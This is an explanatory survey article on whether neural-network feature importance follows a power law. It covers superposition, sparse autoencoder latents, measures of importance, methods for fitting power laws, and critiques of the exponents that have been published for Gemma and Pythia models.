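# Power-law feature importance in neural networks and the capacity needed to keep the most important features

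## Features, layer width and power laws

Power-law feature importance is the hypothesis that when a neural network's internal features are ranked by how much they contribute to its performance, their importance falls as a fixed power of rank, much as word frequency does in a long text. A few features then matter far more than any of the many others. Researchers use the hypothesis mainly to reason about network size. A narrower network has room for fewer features, and if researchers know how fast importance falls, they can estimate how much performance the network loses when the least important features no longer fit.

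### Activation vectors and features

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called its activation vector, from the previous layer's list. The length of this vector, m, is the layer's width. Pythia-410M, an open language model with about 400 million parameters, has 24 layers of width 1,024. At every layer, each token of text (a word or a piece of one) has an activation vector of 1,024 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 1,024-dimensional space.

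A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers, for instance that the text is in French, or that it mentions a dog. The tidy arrangement would be one number per feature, and some units of image-recognition networks come close to it. In language models this seems to be rare, and a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. Most work on the subject therefore models a feature as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the model in a form that later papers have largely kept. Feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ and, on a given input, a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. With F features in all, the activation vector is the sum

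h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F.

The best-known evidence that features are represented as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have their own direction.

The notion of a feature is less precise than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or only properties that humans understand. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Some features may also need more than one direction. For example, a feature whose values lie on a circle needs two. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) focus on such cases in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling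 in the presence of feature manifolds*.

### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If features have perpendicular directions, projecting the activation vector onto one feature's direction recovers that feature without any contribution from the others. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

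A small example from the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows both why this can work and how it fails. Three features are represented in a two-dimensional plane by arrows of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart. If the first feature is active with value t and the other two are absent, projecting onto the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two negative numbers are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the readout of another. If feature values are never negative, replacing every negative readout with zero, as the common activation function ReLU does, makes the readout in this example exactly right.

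If two features are active at once, both with value t, the readout for each is t/2, half its true value. If all three are active with value t, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero. An input with no active features also gives zero, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

So the arrangement helps only if features are rarely active together. A feature is active with probability p, and its sparsity is 1 − p. If each of the three features is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or roughly one in a hundred of the inputs on which any feature is active. Wide layers also have far more room than a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. How many of those features a network can read back is a separate question, which depends on the decoder and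 on how much error is acceptable.

### Sparse autoencoders and principal directions

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, unlike in a toy network, where the experimenter chooses them. Researchers usually estimate this list with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded activations of the first. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero latent by that latent's own direction and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. This sum has the same form as the formula for h above, so researchers take a latent's value as an estimate of fᵢ and its decoder direction as an estimate of wᵢ.

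Training a sparse autoencoder has to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents low. One way is to add a penalty on latent activity to the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead kept only the k largest latents on each input and set the others to zero. They used this method to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on Pythia-410M. In a middle layer, they counted about 28,700 latents that were active more than once per 100,000 tokens, or about 28 per dimension of the layer.

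Such counts are estimates that depend on how the autoencoder was built. Some latents go dead during training, meaning they never activate again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, while 7% died in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures. Several latents can also split a single feature. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle, which is one two-dimensional feature. The autoencoders used all their latents to cover it, with each latent active on a different part of the circle. Ranking the 24 latents by importance would therefore give 24 moderately important items instead of one very important feature.

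Principal directions are an older tool that needs no second network. The first is the direction along which a large set of activation vectors varies most after their mean is subtracted. Each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to m directions for an m-dimensional layer. The variances along these directions, sorted from largest to smallest, form the covariance spectrum, which has an exact definition and takes little compute. A purely linear network with limited width does best by storing the leading principal directions.

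Principal components are not features, though. There are at most m of them, and they are always perpendicular, so they cannot match the overlapping feature directions in a layer with superposition. In the example with three arrows, if the three features are independent and vary equally, the activations spread equally along every direction of the plane. The spectrum is then two equal numbers, which do not show that there is a third feature.

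### Zipf's law and the straight line

Whichever objects one ranks, the power-law hypothesis has the same form. With features ranked i = 1 to F, the importance of the i-th is

I(i) = C · i^(−β),

where C is the importance of the first feature and β is the importance exponent. The case β = 1 is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it for words: the second most frequent word of a text occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 and "and" 28,852. Starting from the count for "the", the law predicts 34,986 and 23,324 for the other two, so it does well on the second word and rather less well on the third.

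Doubling the rank multiplies importance by 2^(−β), whatever the starting rank. The table gives this factor for three values of β and shows what each implies for a list of 10,000 features.

| β | Effect of doubling the rank | Importance at rank 100, relative to rank 1 | Share of total importance in the top 100 | Features needed for 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 71% | 1/10 | 9% | about 8,100 |
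| 1 | falls to 50% | 1/100 | 53% | about 3,800 |
| 2 | falls to 25% | 1/10,000 | 99.4% | 6 |

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log I = log C − β log i, so a power law is a straight line with slope −β on a log-log plot, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Most papers identify a power law and estimate its exponent this way. The test is lenient because logarithmic axes make large differences look small. Real curves often bend, even for word frequencies, the best-known example of a power law. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* describes a second, steeper slope for rare words, with an exponent above 2. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) applied formal goodness-of-fit tests to three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English texts. The most successful version fitted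 more than 40% of the texts, which they considered a good result.

The value β = 1 also marks a mathematical boundary. Above it, the total importance stays finite however long the list grows. At or below it, the total grows without limit as features are added, and the answer to "what share do the top features hold?" depends on where the list ends. Theories that assume an endless list of items with frequencies adding up to one therefore need β above 1, and their authors tend to write the exponent as 1 + α with α positive. (Sarkar and Deka, confusingly, use α for sparsity.)

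### Why the exponent matters

Suppose a layer can hold only k of its F features and training fills it with the most important ones. The loss from narrowing the layer is then the tail sum, the total importance of all features ranked below k. With β = 2, a handful of features accounts for nearly all the importance, so a drastically narrower network could do almost as well as the original. With β = 0.5, much of the importance is spread across low-ranked features, so every cut hurts performance. Converting k into a width also requires knowing how many features fit per dimension, which depends on superposition.

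In distillation, engineers train a small student network to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Below a certain size, the student's loss stops falling at a floor that further training does not lower. Sarkar and Deka attribute this floor to features that do not fit in the student. Compression works because importance is concentrated in the few top features, so dropping thousands of the others adds little to the loss. Sarkar and Deka credit the "heavy tail" of the importance distribution instead, which is unfortunate wording because a heavier tail gives the low-ranked features more importance and so makes dropping them add more to the loss.

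### Where the assumption comes from

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a small network compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature i by a weight Iᵢ, the feature's importance. The team set these weights by hand, using geometric decay rather than a power law. One early experiment used 0.7ⁱ with 20 features, and another used 0.9ⁱ with 80. With 0.7ⁱ, the twentieth feature has about 1/900 of the importance of the first, compared with 1/20 under Zipf's law, where importance is proportional to 1/i. A footnote mentions that the team often imagined infinitely many features with importance approaching zero, and the paper lists estimating the importance curve of real models among its open questions. Sarkar and Deka reused the same toy model four years later and set importance to 1/i.

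The other source is the study of scaling laws, which describe how a model's test loss falls roughly as a power of its size, training data or computing budget. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a popular suggestion that these power laws come from power laws in the data, such as word frequencies. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out an early version with a learner that only memorises, so it answers correctly on items it has seen and fails on new ones. If item frequencies follow a power law with exponent β above 1, the error after n examples falls as n to the power −(β − 1)/β. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced items with discrete skills whose frequency of use follows a power law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, include width explicitly. Their model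 predicts each token from the one before it through a bottleneck of fixed width, and they derive the excess loss from the width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

A power law in the loss does not imply a power law in the features. Hutter found that even exponentially decaying frequencies give a power-law learning curve, with exponent 1. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on random walks over graphs showed power-law scaling although the data had no explicit power law, and other work in which superposition alone produced such scaling. The exponent for features therefore has to come from measuring features, which requires choosing what to measure. In the toy models, a feature's importance is its weight in the squared error,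 while in the scaling theories it is how often an item or a skill comes up.

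## What makes one feature more important than another

Papers on power-law importance rank features by at least six quantities, and a feature can rank first by one and last by another. The power-law exponents can also differ between quantities, although simple rules relate some of them.

### Six measures

The first is the weight Iᵢ in a toy model's loss, which the experimenter sets independently of how often the feature is active. If the network drops feature i and outputs zero in its place, the expected loss on that feature is

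Iᵢ · E[fᵢ²],

where E stands for the average over all inputs. A heavily weighted feature therefore costs little to drop if it is almost always absent. The author of *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, a blog post, varied weights and sparsity separately in small networks. With equal weights, the networks left out some of the most frequent features, which by this formula cost the most to drop. One reader suggested that frequent features need more of a dimension to themselves, so leaving one out makes room for several rare ones.

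Trained language models have no importance weights, so researchers estimate importance from feature activations. A feature's firing frequency, pᵢ, is the share of inputs on which it is active. Its maximum activation is the largest value it reaches over a large dataset, so this measure depends on a single input and ignores frequency. Mean squared activation, E[fᵢ²], combines frequency and size. It equals pᵢ · sᵢ, where sᵢ is the feature's average squared value when active.

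Variance along a direction measures how far activations spread around their mean. If a feature is active with probability p and always has the value a when active, its mean squared activation is pa² and its variance is p(1 − p)a². For a rare feature, the two are almost equal. For a feature that is always on, the variance is zero however large a is. Earlier work found coordinates with huge, nearly constant values on every token, and setting them to zero destroys the model's performance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, kept the mean of what appear to be the same coordinates in GPT-2, removed the variation around it, and found no harm.

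The sixth measure is how much the loss rises when a feature is removed. In ablation, researchers delete the feature from the activation vector, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. The two common versions replace the feature's value with zero or with its average. Ablating every feature takes many runs. Attribution approximates the effect with less compute by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output, so one backward pass is enough to score every feature.

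For small changes, a formula connects ablation to the other measures. Deleting feature i shifts the model's output probabilities by roughly ½ gᵢ fᵢ², where fᵢ is the feature's activation and gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to movement along the feature's direction. The shift is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If sensitivity is about the same on all inputs, the average shift is ½ gᵢ E[fᵢ²], where E[fᵢ²] is the mean squared activation. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, with variance in place of mean squared activation.

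The approximation works well for single latents. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), the effects of 303 ablations in Pythia-410M had a rank correlation of 0.997 with predictions that included sensitivity, and 0.896 with activation size alone. Activation size is therefore a fair guide to how much an active latent matters, but it is systematically off for some kinds of latent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating latents tied to a single token does more damage than ablating other latents with equally large activations.

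### Converting one exponent into another

Mean squared activation is pᵢ · sᵢ, so if frequency falls as i^(−a) and squared size as i^(−b) along the same ranking, mean squared activation falls as i^(−(a+b)). When activation size does not depend on rank, b is zero and mean squared activation has the same exponent as frequency. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) reports exponents that fit this case, 1.00 to 1.20 for frequency and 1.03 to 1.27 for mean squared activation. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve is sorted separately and different latents could be at the top of each.

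The same rule extends to loss. If sensitivity scales with rank as i^(−c), the exponent for the effect on the output is a + b + c. When sensitivity rises with rank, c is negative, so importance is less concentrated than the activations are.

Squaring a quantity doubles its power-law exponent. Many programs that compute principal directions report singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, so an exponent of 0.5 for singular values means β = 1 for variance. A score that multiplies a latent's mean squared activation by the variance it explains accidentally counts squared activation twice, which turns β = 1 into β = 2 and makes importance look far more concentrated.

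### Three invented features

Suppose a language model has one feature for formal English, one for the first token of a document and one for being in the middle of a fixed phrase. Each feature has its own constant value when active, so that value is also its maximum. The loss measures prediction error in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm. Adding 2 nats to the loss on a token reduces the model's probability for the correct token to about a seventh of what it was.

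| Feature | Frequency | Value when active | Mean squared activation | Variance | Loss rise when active (nats) | Average loss rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal English | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| First token | 0.2% | 20 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Fixed phrase | 0.5% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 |

The formal-English feature is the most frequent of the three. The first-token feature has the highest maximum activation, mean squared activation and variance. The fixed-phrase feature accounts for 2% of the three features' squared activation but 97% of their effect on the loss. It therefore has by far the largest effect on the loss per unit of squared activation, a ratio that corresponds to the weight Iᵢ in a toy model.

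If an engineer had room for only two features and ranked them by mean squared activation, they would drop the fixed-phrase feature, which would increase the loss by 0.01 nats. Dropping the first-token feature instead would increase the loss by a hundredth as much.

### Ranking by activation

Peter and Søgaard trained sparse autoencoders with up to 65,536 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They ranked the latents by mean squared activation and by frequency, kept only the highest-ranked ones, and measured the reconstruction error. Ranking by mean squared activation gave a lower error however many latents they kept. The definitions nearly imply this result. Reconstruction error is a squared error, and removing a latent increases it by that latent's mean squared activation, provided that the latent's direction has length one and does not overlap with the others.

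A good reconstruction may not preserve the model's predictions. Peter and Søgaard also fed the reconstructed activations back into Gemma and found that its language-model loss correlated with reconstruction error at only about 0.8. They point out that reconstruction error treats all directions as equally important. This correlation is for whole reconstructions, where the errors of thousands of latents partly average out, so the agreement could well be worse for individual latents.

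### Directions with high variance and little effect

In the final layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy found that two of the 768 principal directions hold 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along both did almost nothing to the predictions. Keeping only the top 32 directions, with 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29 to 269. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing.)

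Quemy also moved activation vectors a fixed small distance and measured how far the output shifted. Moving along the eight directions with the most variance shifted the output by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight most sensitive ones.

Salfati reports a similar collapse in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping about 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. This result is hard to reconcile with his report that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. If sensitivity were that uniform, his formula would make importance as concentrated as variance, and the eight directions he kept should have preserved most of the importance.

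Variance is sometimes a reasonable guide to importance. In the final layers of Pythia-70M and three Qwen models, Quemy found that variance was spread over many directions and that ranking by variance did about as well as ranking by effect on the output scores. He treats the concentration of variance as a trait of each architecture and found no such concentration in Pythia-70M. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction has about 93% of the variance in several middle layers of Pythia-160M, so knowing the model family is not enough to tell whether variance is a reliable guide.

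Training can also give equally important features unequal variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of bits through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the first two principal directions reflected almost nothing of the hard one. Teaching the hard property first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

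### Ranking by effect on the output

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical score ranked first for this kind of task barely changed that probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activation vector was only a quarter as large. Guo et al. chose this example after the main analysis, but the pattern holds more widely. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases, while correlations did so in 17–35%. Correlations scored below chance partly because many of the latents never fired at the one position where the correlations were measured, and the resulting predictions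 of no change were counted as wrong.

Frequent features can even be less important than rare ones. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, scored latents by attribution. In three of four types of sparse autoencoder, rarely active latents were more likely to have a high score. In the fourth type, which keeps the k largest latents, frequent latents scored higher.

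They also compared autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. From the smallest to the largest, the number of latents that fired grew 15.6-fold, while the number with attribution above a fixed cutoff grew only 4.35-fold. But this gap depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff ten times lower, the number of latents above it grew 21-fold.

A feature's effect on the output can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ. Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores correlated at 0.84 with the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, but at only 0.36 with the effect of setting latents to zero and 0.19 with the effect of setting them to their average. Importance also depends on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers suppressed a set of representations linked to words the model might say. The model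 still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. A ranking by loss on ordinary text would probably place those representations lower than a ranking by reasoning performance would.

The causal effects of latents are very unequal, as a power law would require. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports ablation results for 300 latents from each of nine autoencoders. Across the autoencoders, the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median, and the top 5% of latents had 36–73% of the total effect. If 300 effects followed Zipf's law exactly, the largest would be 150 times the median and the top 5% would have 53% of the total. But a few latents produce most of the inequality, and removing the largest one from a sample of 240 cut one measure of spread from 42 to 7. Samples of this size cannot determine an exponent or distinguish a power law from other steep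 curves.

It is also unclear whether compression preserves the features with the largest effects. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares latents that survived pruning, the removal of some of a model's weights, with latents that did not. Ablating either kind changed the output by nearly the same amount. A small student could still learn the most important features first, because training a narrower network is different from pruning a finished one.

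### When importances do not add up

A tail sum assumes that each feature has an importance of its own and that these can be added. For squared error, one can write down when that is true. If a set of features with directions of length one disappears from the activation vector, the error is

E‖Σ fᵢwᵢ‖² = Σ E[fᵢ²] + Σ E[fᵢfⱼ](wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different features. It vanishes if the directions are perpendicular or the features are never active together, and it stays small for sparse features that are active independently. Correlated features with overlapping directions are another matter. Two features that share a direction and are always active together with value 1 cost 1 each to remove separately, and 4 to remove together.

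Correlation also makes it hard to tell which feature the network uses. Guo and colleagues consider two coordinates that always have the same value, in a model that uses only the second. Either one predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect on the output.

Redundancy can also make the sum of separate effects differ from the joint effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example involving attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in a task where GPT-2 small has to choose the right name to finish a sentence. Removing eleven heads separately gave effects that added up to 0.67, while removing them together had an effect of 1.30, because some heads act as backups for others. The effects were roughly additive for a random set of the same size. On the same task, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that GPT-2 still got 98.4% of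 answers right after 15 latents that respond to names were ablated. The sum can also be too high. In a model of single-cell biology, the effect of removing related features together was a median of 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, according to *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026).

Some features matter only in combination, which *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) calls synergy. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the hard property is whether the sum of four bits is odd. If the bits are independent coin flips, any three of them give no information about the answer. Each bit therefore has zero importance when measured by what it predicts alone, but ablating any one of them reduces prediction to chance and raises the loss by 0.69 nats. Ablating all four together also raises the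 loss by 0.69 nats, although the four separate increases add up to 2.77.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring such interactions by keeping random subsets of latents, recording the model's behaviour for each subset, and fitting the best sum of individual effects. The share of variation that this sum doesn't explain is due to interactions. If either of two latents is enough to produce the behaviour, and each is kept half the time, that share is one third.

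Quemy tested the additive rule on the final layer of GPT-2 small, ranking directions by a combination of variance and sensitivity. Adding up the expected damage from each dropped direction predicted that keeping about 128 of the 768 directions would bring perplexity within 15% of the intact network's, but it actually took 384 to 512. Quemy attributes the error to rare tokens, which contribute little to an average over all text and are damaged too much for the small-change formula to be accurate.

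## Measured importance of sparse autoencoder latents

Firing frequency and mean squared activation take the least compute of any importance measure, because one pass over a sample of text gives both for every latent of a sparse autoencoder. Published values of the exponent β for latents range from 0.57 to 3.05, and nearly all are based on one of these two measures. Much of this spread probably comes from how researchers fitted the curves and how the autoencoders divided up the features. It is also doubtful whether the curves are power laws.

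### How to test for a power law

Researchers usually fit a straight line by least squares to a log-log plot of importance against rank. They cite the line's R², the share of the variation in log importance that it accounts for, as evidence of a power law. This is weak evidence, because sorting guarantees that importance falls with rank, and a falling line fits any falling curve to some extent. If importance decays exponentially with rank, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, R² is 0.75 for a long list, whatever the rate of decay. If importance is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, R² is about 0.82, whatever the width of the bell.

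The fitted exponent also depends on the range of ranks included in the fit. Least squares gives every latent the same weight, and in a list of 65,536 latents, 90% come after rank 6,553. These latents take up a fifth of the logarithmic axis but largely determine the slope. If the curve steepens in the tail, a line fitted to the whole list is steeper than one fitted only to the earlier ranks.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter procedure with three steps. They first choose a minimum value above which the power law might hold, and estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that makes the observed values most probable. Next they generate artificial data sets from the fitted law and count how many deviate from it more than the real data do. If 10% or fewer do, they reject the power law. Finally they compare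 the power law with alternatives, such as the log-normal and a truncated power law that decays exponentially at the largest values. For each alternative, they divide the probability of the data under the power law by its probability under the alternative, and take the logarithm. The result is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the alternative does, and a significance test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

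They applied these steps to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, such as city populations and earthquake intensities. The power law passed the second step in 17 of them. After the third step it was convincing in only one, the word frequencies of *Moby Dick*. The comparison ruled out the log-normal in one data set, and the truncated form was clearly better for almost a dozen. In *Moby Dick*, the power law covers only words that occur at least seven times, about 3,000 of the novel's 19,000 different words.

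Their exponent γ is a density exponent, which describes how the number of items falls as their value rises. It converts to a rank exponent β = 1/(γ − 1), a formula that also appears in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026). For *Moby Dick*, γ is 1.95, so β is 1.05.

A least-squares fit to ranked values can give a reasonable estimate of a power law's exponent. On 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with a β of 0.67, Clauset and colleagues got the equivalent of 0.64 from a ranked plot and 2 from a line through a histogram. But a ranked plot gives an exponent just as readily when the data follow some other curve. Distributions that fit the observed values equally well can also differ enormously when extrapolated, which matters for features too rare for any autoencoder to have found.

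The stricter procedure is also limited here because it tests only values above a minimum, which belong to the highest-ranked latents. The low-ranked features that a narrow network would drop could well fall below that minimum and be excluded from the test.

### Published exponents for language models

Peter and Søgaard, Michaud et al., and Sarkar and Deka each give power-law exponents for language models, but none reports a likelihood comparison. Michaud et al. examined autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models.

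| Source | Model and layer | Latents | Sample | Measure | Ranks fitted | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2B, second layer | 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 | 100,000 tokens | Frequency | Not stated | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Same | Same | Same | Mean squared activation | Not stated | 1.03 to 1.27 |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer not stated | About 16,000 | Not stated | Frequency | 100 to 10,000 | 0.74 |
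| Michaud and colleagues | Same | About 32,000 | Not stated | Frequency | 100 to 10,000 | 0.57 |
| Sarkar and Deka | Pythia-410M, layers 8, 12 and 16 | 32,768 | Not stated | Mean squared activation | Not stated | 3.05 |

Peter and Søgaard proposed that the importance of latents follows a power law in general. Their power-law fits had an R² of 0.87 to 0.89 for frequency and 0.74 to 0.86 for mean squared activation. The upper figures are a little better than a log-normal would give, and the lowest is no better than exponential decay. Both curves were roughly straight in the middle and fell more steeply in the tail. The paper also gives exponents of 0.54 to 0.72 for the covariance of the decoder directions, but these measure how the directions are spread out and don't account for how often the latents fire.

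The measurements on Gemma seem to differ on whether β is above or below 1, and the different fitting ranges may be enough to explain this. Michaud and colleagues stopped at rank 10,000, whereas an R² as low as 0.74 suggests that Peter and Søgaard fitted the whole list, including the steep tail.

A log-normal curve shows how large this effect can be. If the natural logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 1.2 in every autoencoder, a line through the whole list gives an exponent of 1.08, which is within Peter and Søgaard's range. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the average exponent is 0.73 for 16,384 latents and 0.58 for 32,768, almost exactly what Michaud and colleagues measured. The larger autoencoder has a smaller exponent because rank 10,000 is only 31% of the way down its list, compared with 61% for the smaller autoencoder.

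So a curve that is nowhere a power law can produce all the frequency exponents in the table. The close match is partly luck, since the autoencoders differ in type and perhaps in layer, and Peter and Søgaard's R² suggests their real curves are somewhat straighter than a log-normal. Still, neither set of exponents is good evidence that a single β describes the latents.

### A sign problem in the Gemma Scope estimate

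Michaud and colleagues write the frequency of feature i as i^(−(1+α)), and their account of how autoencoders allocate latents depends on α. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and concluded that, if each latent corresponds to one feature, α is about 0.5 to 0.7. In their notation, the slope is −(1+α), so these measurements give α values of −0.43 and −0.26. They seem to have treated the slope as −α.

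A positive α means β is above 1, but the measured slopes put β below 1, where the total frequency has no limit and the formulas for a positive α do not apply.

They also offer a second estimate, which they call highly speculative. If larger language models have lower loss because they learn rarer features, the exponent of the scaling law relating loss to model size should equal α. Published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would make β 1.07 and 1.34. This argument does give a positive α, but it assumes the link between features and loss that measuring latents could have tested.

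### What a sample of 100,000 tokens can show

In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a latent that fires on average once per 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of never firing. If it never fires, it is missing from the logarithmic plot, because zero has no logarithm. Part of the steep tail that Peter and Søgaard found could therefore be an artifact of sampling.

If tokens were independent, this could explain only the very end of the curve. Their smallest autoencoder keeps 64 latents active on each token, so the sample contains 6.4 million firings. If these were spread over 16,384 latents according to a power law with β = 1.2, even the last latent would fire about 11 times. For the largest autoencoder, with 256 active latents per token and β = 1, the last latent would fire about 33 times. A power law would therefore have remained visible, with some noise, down to the last latent, so the latents that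 fired only once or twice were already well below the power-law line.

But tokens from the same document are not independent. The researchers used passages of up to 512 tokens, so a 100,000-token sample holds about 200 full-length passages. A latent for a subject that comes up in one passage in a thousand, and that fires on 100 tokens each time, would fire about 20 times per sample on average but have an 82% chance of not firing at all in any particular sample. It is unclear how much of the tail this dependence explains. Repeating the measurement on a hundred times as much text would help to find out.

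The frequencies of the most active latents are also limited, because a latent cannot fire more than once per token. If Zipf's law held exactly for the 16,384 latents with 64 active per token, the top latent would fire 6.2 times per token. The top six latents must therefore fall below the Zipf line, as must about the top 20 in the largest autoencoder. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in an autoencoder with 32,768 latents that they trained on a text-search model. A group of the top latents was saturated, and the frequencies of the rest fell less steeply than word frequencies do. They call the distribution approximately Zipfian but do not give an exponent.

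### The same latents on different data

How often a latent fires depends on the data as well as on the network. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) trained an autoencoder with 18,432 latents on the last layer of SigLIP2, an image-recognition network, and applied it without retraining to seven other image collections. The number of images in which each latent fired was very uneven across latents, with a distribution they call Zipfian-like.

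Most of the collections cover a narrow subject, such as birds, cars or aircraft. A latent for headlights could be common in one collection and almost absent from another, which would change the ranking and possibly the slope. An exponent for a language model likewise depends on both the model and the body of text used to measure it.

Han and colleagues' counting method probably makes the distribution steeper. An average image activated about 3,100 latents, but they kept only the 16 strongest, to remove what they regarded as a noisy tail. A latent that was often active but rarely among the 16 strongest would hardly be counted. Their counts are therefore not comparable with the firing frequencies for Gemma.

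### The shape of the Pythia-410M curve

Sarkar and Deka measure the importance of each latent in Pythia-410M by its mean squared activation. They describe the curve of importance against rank as a power law in which about 20 latents dominate. The curve drops sharply near rank 3,000, where thousands of latents fall to an importance of about 10⁻⁷. They use this curve to predict the loss of narrower student models.

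The tail sums for layer 12 suggest a more gradual decline. The 25,219 latents below rank 3,446 have a total importance of 0.0795. If each had an importance of 10⁻⁷, the total would be only 0.0025. The difference between two successive tail sums, divided by the number of latents between them, gives the average importance in that stretch of the ranking. Comparing the averages of neighbouring stretches gives a local power-law exponent.

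| Ranks | Average importance | Exponent relative to the previous stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 3,447 to 6,892 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| 6,893 to 13,784 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| 13,785 to 20,676 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 |
| 20,677 to 27,568 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 5 |

By these figures, importance gets close to 10⁻⁷ only near the end of the list. Either the plot and the tail sums use different units or the description of the cliff is wrong. The exponent also more than triples along the list, so no single power law fits below rank 3,446. The steepening resembles what Peter and Søgaard saw in Gemma.

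The stated exponent of 3.05 appears once, without a method or a range of ranks, in a remark about how the students' loss depends on width. As a rank exponent, it matches the curve only around rank 17,000. It may instead be a density exponent like those Clauset and colleagues use, in which case β would be 0.49. That would not fit the tail sums either, because every local exponent in the table is well above 1.

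Neither value agrees with the toy model in the same paper, where the i-th feature has importance 1/i (Zipf's law). Sarkar and Deka say this matches the distributions in real autoencoders, but their supporting log-log plot shows the toy model's own weights, which form a straight line by construction. Under Zipf's law, the tail sum below rank 20,676 would be 15% of the tail sum below rank 3,446, but in their measurements it is 2%. Zipf's law might still describe the top 3,000 latents, which the published tail sums do not cover.

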